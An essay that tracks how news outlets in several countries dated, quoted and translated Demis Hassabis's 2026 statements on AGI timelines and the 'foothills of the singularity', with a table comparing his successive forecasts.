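Hassabis spoke at Stanford in the week of I/O, about a month before the university's business school published the talk on 18 June. Readers who go by the publication date will therefore mistake it for a June statement. In the transcript (McDowell, 2026), Jonathan Levin, Stanford's president, asks Hassabis about something he said "earlier this week" at a big Google event.

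If Hassabis gave the talk in June, he still expected AGI around 2030 a month after the conference, but if he gave it in the same week as his Fast Company interview, he had only repeated the forecast within a few days.

Levin quoted the line as "we're in the foothills of the singularity", so he had picked up the present-tense version within days. Hassabis answered with what he called "the full thing", which restored the perspective of looking back from the future, and added "maybe I'm thinking 10 years from now". The summary at the top of the school's page omits "maybe" and starts the quotation with "Ten years from now", which makes a passing thought read like part of a prepared line.

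He also gave Levin his clearest definition of the singularity, as the era people will be "in and around when the advent of AGI happens". Such an era can begin somewhat before AGI arrives, which makes it easier to reconcile his two other answers from that week, that the singularity is "the era that we're in" and that it is the era after AGI arrives. He thought 2026 was "the beginnings of that", with a lot more work to do.

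The claim that AI would have 100 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution also appears in the transcript. Hassabis gave Levin the two factors of ten and then multiplied them himself, saying "So that's like a hundred X". He probably did the same on stage with Mike Allen that week.

The automatically generated transcript gives the AGI forecast as "20, 30 plus or minus a year". Someone skimming could read that as 20 or 30 years, although Hassabis had just said AGI was only a few years away.

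### Six years, and other June arithmetic

Gagadget, a Ukrainian technology site, covered the Stanford talk in *Прощавай, робото* (2026), or "Goodbye, work". The page's code contains two short summaries. The one for search engines says AGI will arrive by 2030. The other, which social networks and messaging apps can display with a shared link, says the head of Google DeepMind predicts human-level intelligence "in just six years".

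The summary's six years, counted from June 2026, would end in 2032, but the article itself gives 2030, which was four years away. Whoever wrote the summary, or a language model using an outdated current year, may have subtracted 2024 from 2030. The six could also come from the article's margin of error of "one to two years" either way, which extends the forecast to 2032, although the article's translation of Hassabis's own words is "plus or minus a year". The subtraction is more likely, since a writer who wanted to stress how soon AGI was coming would be unlikely to choose the latest year in the range.

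InternetUA's *AGI може з’явитися до 2030 року* (2026) ("AGI could appear by 2030"), published on 9 June, gives the same margin of one to two years. InternetUA credits another site, kurazh.org, but its Ukrainian version of the Hassabis quotation matches Gagadget's word for word. Gagadget ended its article with a plug for its own story about how much water AI uses, and InternetUA's text turns this into a warning from unnamed "experts". The story therefore probably passed from Gagadget through kurazh.org to InternetUA. InternetUA's version omits the six years, which someone copying the visible text would not have seen.

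Both Ukrainian articles replaced Hassabis's "foothills" metaphor, which described approaching the singularity, with an event dated 2030. Gagadget called AGI itself "the point of technological singularity", and InternetUA called it a real technological singularity.

The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) kept Hassabis's metaphor but misread the ten years. Its article of 24 June quotes him as saying that in ten years "we will understand that we stood at the feet of the singularity", then explains that this means reaching a point where AI passes human intelligence and goes on improving beyond human control. Hassabis was saying when people would look back, but Ynet's explanation could suggest that runaway AI will arrive in ten years. Since the article also says AGI will arrive by 2030, readers might think he forecast human-level machines in 2030 and uncontrollable ones around 2036, when he forecast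 only the first.

Ynet was otherwise careful. It separated the Stanford quotations from those of another interview "last month", in which Hassabis discussed the skills people would need, and it included his caution that much work remained. Its writer seems not to have known that the Stanford talk also took place the previous month.

### The July essay

Hassabis told Levin that he had ideas about regulation and would probably talk about them later in the year. He published them on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed an American standards body to test the most capable AI models, modelled on the one that oversees US brokerage firms. Laboratories would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, models would have to pass them to be sold in the US market. The body could also coordinate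 a slowdown in development.

The essay appeared on X and Hassabis's Substack, and the DeepMind Institute, the lab's outlet for essays about AGI, also lists it. Its third sentence is the foothills line from the keynote, which now begins "When we look back on this time in the decades to come". After "singularity", Hassabis added "nothing less than the dawning of a new age for humanity". In the last paragraph he promises a "new golden age of scientific discovery and progress", a phrase that also comes from the close of the keynote. If an article quotes only "standing in the foothills of the singularity" or the golden age phrase, readers cannot tell which text it is quoting unless it names the source.

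The July reports distinguished the later statement from the May remarks fairly well. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'*, an opinion piece from 24 July, quotes the new version of the sentence, including "in the decades to come", and attributes it to Hassabis's latest essay on X. Its writer found "a tinge of nervousness" in the essay.

*Nadie sabe con certeza qué va a ocurrir* (Marquez, 2026) appeared on the Spanish site Xataka two days after the essay came out. The headline, "Nobody knows for certain what will happen", comes from the essay. The article shows part of Hassabis's post on X and links to the rest, so readers can check the date and wording. According to a line under the headline, Hassabis believes that AGI "could" arrive in a few years, although he had written "probably".

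The Decoder, a news site about AI, was the most careful about dates. It noted that Hassabis had already made the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in April, and it dated the foothills remark to "back in May". Its only slip was to treat that phrase only as a remark from two months earlier, although the essay under discussion repeats it near the top.

Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), an exclusive on the essay, used a photograph of Hassabis speaking at I/O. The caption gives the month, but a reader who sees only the picture and headline might think he called for a watchdog on stage.

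### What InternetUA meant by "last month"

On Wednesday 5 August Google published a message to its AI staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Axios reported in its article on AI's architects that Hassabis was handing over day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. The article mentions the foothills phrase in the same sentence as the new job. It dates Sam Altman's remark about being in the singularity to "last month" and Elon Musk's to "last week", but gives no date for Hassabis's, which he "has declared". He had first used the phrase 11 weeks earlier, when he was running the lab, but a reader could easily assume that he said it in connection with the new job.

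Two Ukrainian sites then supplied a date. On 9 August, InternetUA reported that Hassabis had declared "last month" that humanity "stands at the foot of the singularity". The keynote was in May, so this looks like an error of two months. The obvious cause is that Axios had used "last month" about Altman a little further down in its article.

InternetUA, however, had the date right. It copied the story, including the words "last month", from the news site ZN.ua, which published it on 8 August and linked the word "declared" to the July essay on Substack. ZN.ua had also reported on the essay on 15 July, dating the post on X to the day before. InternetUA left out the link, so its readers had no way to check the date.

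ZN.ua gave the essay's date but quoted it inaccurately. Both the essay and the keynote have "were standing". ZN.ua put "stands" inside quotation marks and made humanity the subject, most likely because it was translating Axios's present-tense "we're".

ZN.ua softened Axios's claim that the technology had arrived at the singularity. It opened by saying that leading AI developers increasingly talk about the singularity approaching. That describes Hassabis's view better, although ZN.ua also announced the beginning of a new era in its headline.

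The Chilean outlet El Dínamo published an explainer on the subject the same day, *La IA general y la singularidad* (2026). It opens with the question of why some of AI's leading figures say the singularity has already come, and explains the idea through Vernor Vinge and I. J. Good. Hassabis had not used their definition, though a reader could attribute it to him.

### The October forecast

In October, Ben Cohen interviewed Hassabis for The Wall Street Journal's magazine, which had named Hassabis one of its innovators of the year. Hassabis now expected AGI in two to three years. InternetUA credited Cohen and linked to the interview. Even after translation, the reports that quote Hassabis agree closely on the substance, which is that he expects AGI soon and keeps moving his estimate earlier.

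Headlines presented the same two-to-three-year range differently. 24matins used the early end, "as early as 2028". Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'*, in India's Free Press Journal, used the late end, "Within Three Years". Dobler's *Hassabis rückt seine AGI-Prognose auf zwei bis drei Jahre vor* (2026) gave the whole range in its headline and credited the Journal, then covered what the EU's AI Act requires of companies and by when.

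Most of these reports describe a cut from "three to five years" to "two to three", which makes the change look larger than it was because the two statements were five months apart. Three to five years from the Stanford talk in May 2026 runs from May 2029 to May 2031, while two to three years from October 2026 runs from October 2028 to October 2029. The near end of the range therefore moved about seven months earlier and the far end about 19 months. Measured from the middle of each range, Hassabis brought his AGI estimate forward by about 13 months, rather than the 18 months implied by comparing the headline numbers alone.

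24matins separates the statements more clearly than any other October report. It gives Hassabis's forecast as five to ten years in December 2025, about 2030 in May 2026, and 2028 or 2029 in October, and names the outlet he spoke to in December and in October. It also dates the supporting material, placing the remark about agents as a rehearsal for AGI after I/O and the list of unsolved problems, including memory and learning from experience, in an April conversation with Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups.

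The outlets disagreed about why Hassabis had changed his forecast. 24matins pointed to the progress of agents. 澎湃新闻 wrote that the change was based partly on Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company he also runs, and cited its $2.1 billion funding round in May and its plan to apply for a first clinical trial by the end of 2026. Neither outlet quotes Hassabis giving the reason it reports. Agents are the more plausible explanation because he had been citing them since May, whereas a funding round mainly shows what investors think of the company. Both outlets seem to have used news from earlier in the year to explain his October forecast.

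澎湃新闻 also called Hassabis chief executive of Google DeepMind 11 weeks after he gave up the job. An outdated title makes it harder for readers to tell an October statement from one in May.

*被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* ("Hassabis, whom Google took off the shelf, changes his tune on AGI"), an article by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (程, 2026), mixed the later statements with the May remarks more than any other report. It opens with the quotation "AGI will fully arrive within two to three years", which is firmer than anything the other reports quote. A later heading reads "Standing at the foot of the singularity", with no date or source, and the section below it covers Hassabis's worries about an unprepared public and his October comments on regulation. Readers would naturally think that he had used the image in the new interview and that the singularity was two or three years away, although he was giving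 interviewers a date of about 2030 for AGI when he first used it.

Kanchwala's summary similarly presents the Einstein Test alongside the new forecast, as something Hassabis "also proposed". 程 dates the test to February.

澎湃新闻 quoted Hassabis as telling the Journal that hurried laws on a poorly understood technology would almost certainly be wrong, and that wrong regulation is worse than none. The article never mentions his earlier July essay, and without it he sounds like an opponent of regulation. He had made much the same complaint at Stanford in May, when he said that any rule from two years earlier would by now be "almost certainly the wrong thing". But he also asked there for regulation that could adapt quickly, and in July he described how it might work.

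### Which changes of mind were real

According to 程, Hassabis long thought AGI was at least five to ten years away, shortened his estimate to three to five years at the start of 2026, and now puts it at two to three. The dated statements follow this progression less neatly.

| Date | What Hassabis said | As calendar years |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | "just a few years, maybe within a decade away" | By 2033 |
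| 2025 | "maybe 50% chance" in the next five to ten years | Even odds by some point in 2030–2035 |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| January 2026 | 50 percent by 2030 | Even odds by 2030 |
| May 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

The 2023 statement is the hardest to fit into a steady countdown. *CEO of Google's DeepMind says we could be 'just a few years'* (Bove, 2023) reported it from a Wall Street Journal festival, more than three years before the I/O keynote. The wording, "a few years, maybe within a decade", covers almost any date before 2033, so it may be too vague to compare with later forecasts. If it is taken precisely, the forecast moved later between 2023 and 2025. Either way, the statement rules out the claim that he had always insisted on at least five to ten years.

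Hassabis had already pointed to 2030 in 2025. *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"* (Wilkins, 2025) reported that June that he expected AGI to let people colonise the galaxy "beginning in 2030". In *The Big Interview*, a 2025 conversation with WIRED, the interviewer suggested that AGI was five years away, and Hassabis replied that there were even odds of it arriving within five to ten years.

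That reply makes it hard to know how much he had changed his mind by January. Even odds by 2030 was a big revision if he had meant even odds by 2035, but no revision if he was thinking of the near end of the range, as the interviewer's question invited. His December answer doesn't settle it. 24matins reports that he told Axios five to ten years, and TeamDay's interview summary, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, gives the same range and adds that he set a high bar for AGI. He seems to have used both forms of the forecast for some weeks around the new year.

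Hassabis did shift to a forecast of three to five years, but later than 程 says. In January he was still giving even odds of AGI by 2030. 澎湃新闻 quotes him as saying in April that AGI within five years was very likely, and in May he named 2029 to 2031. The latest date in his range moved from 2035 in December to 2031 in May, the largest change in the table. That change happened before and during the week of the keynote, so reports that he lost his caution in October have the timing wrong.

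The October revision is smaller, but it is clearer because Hassabis himself described it as a change in his estimate. Readers can only infer the earlier revisions by comparing his successive answers, and he was not always answering the same question.
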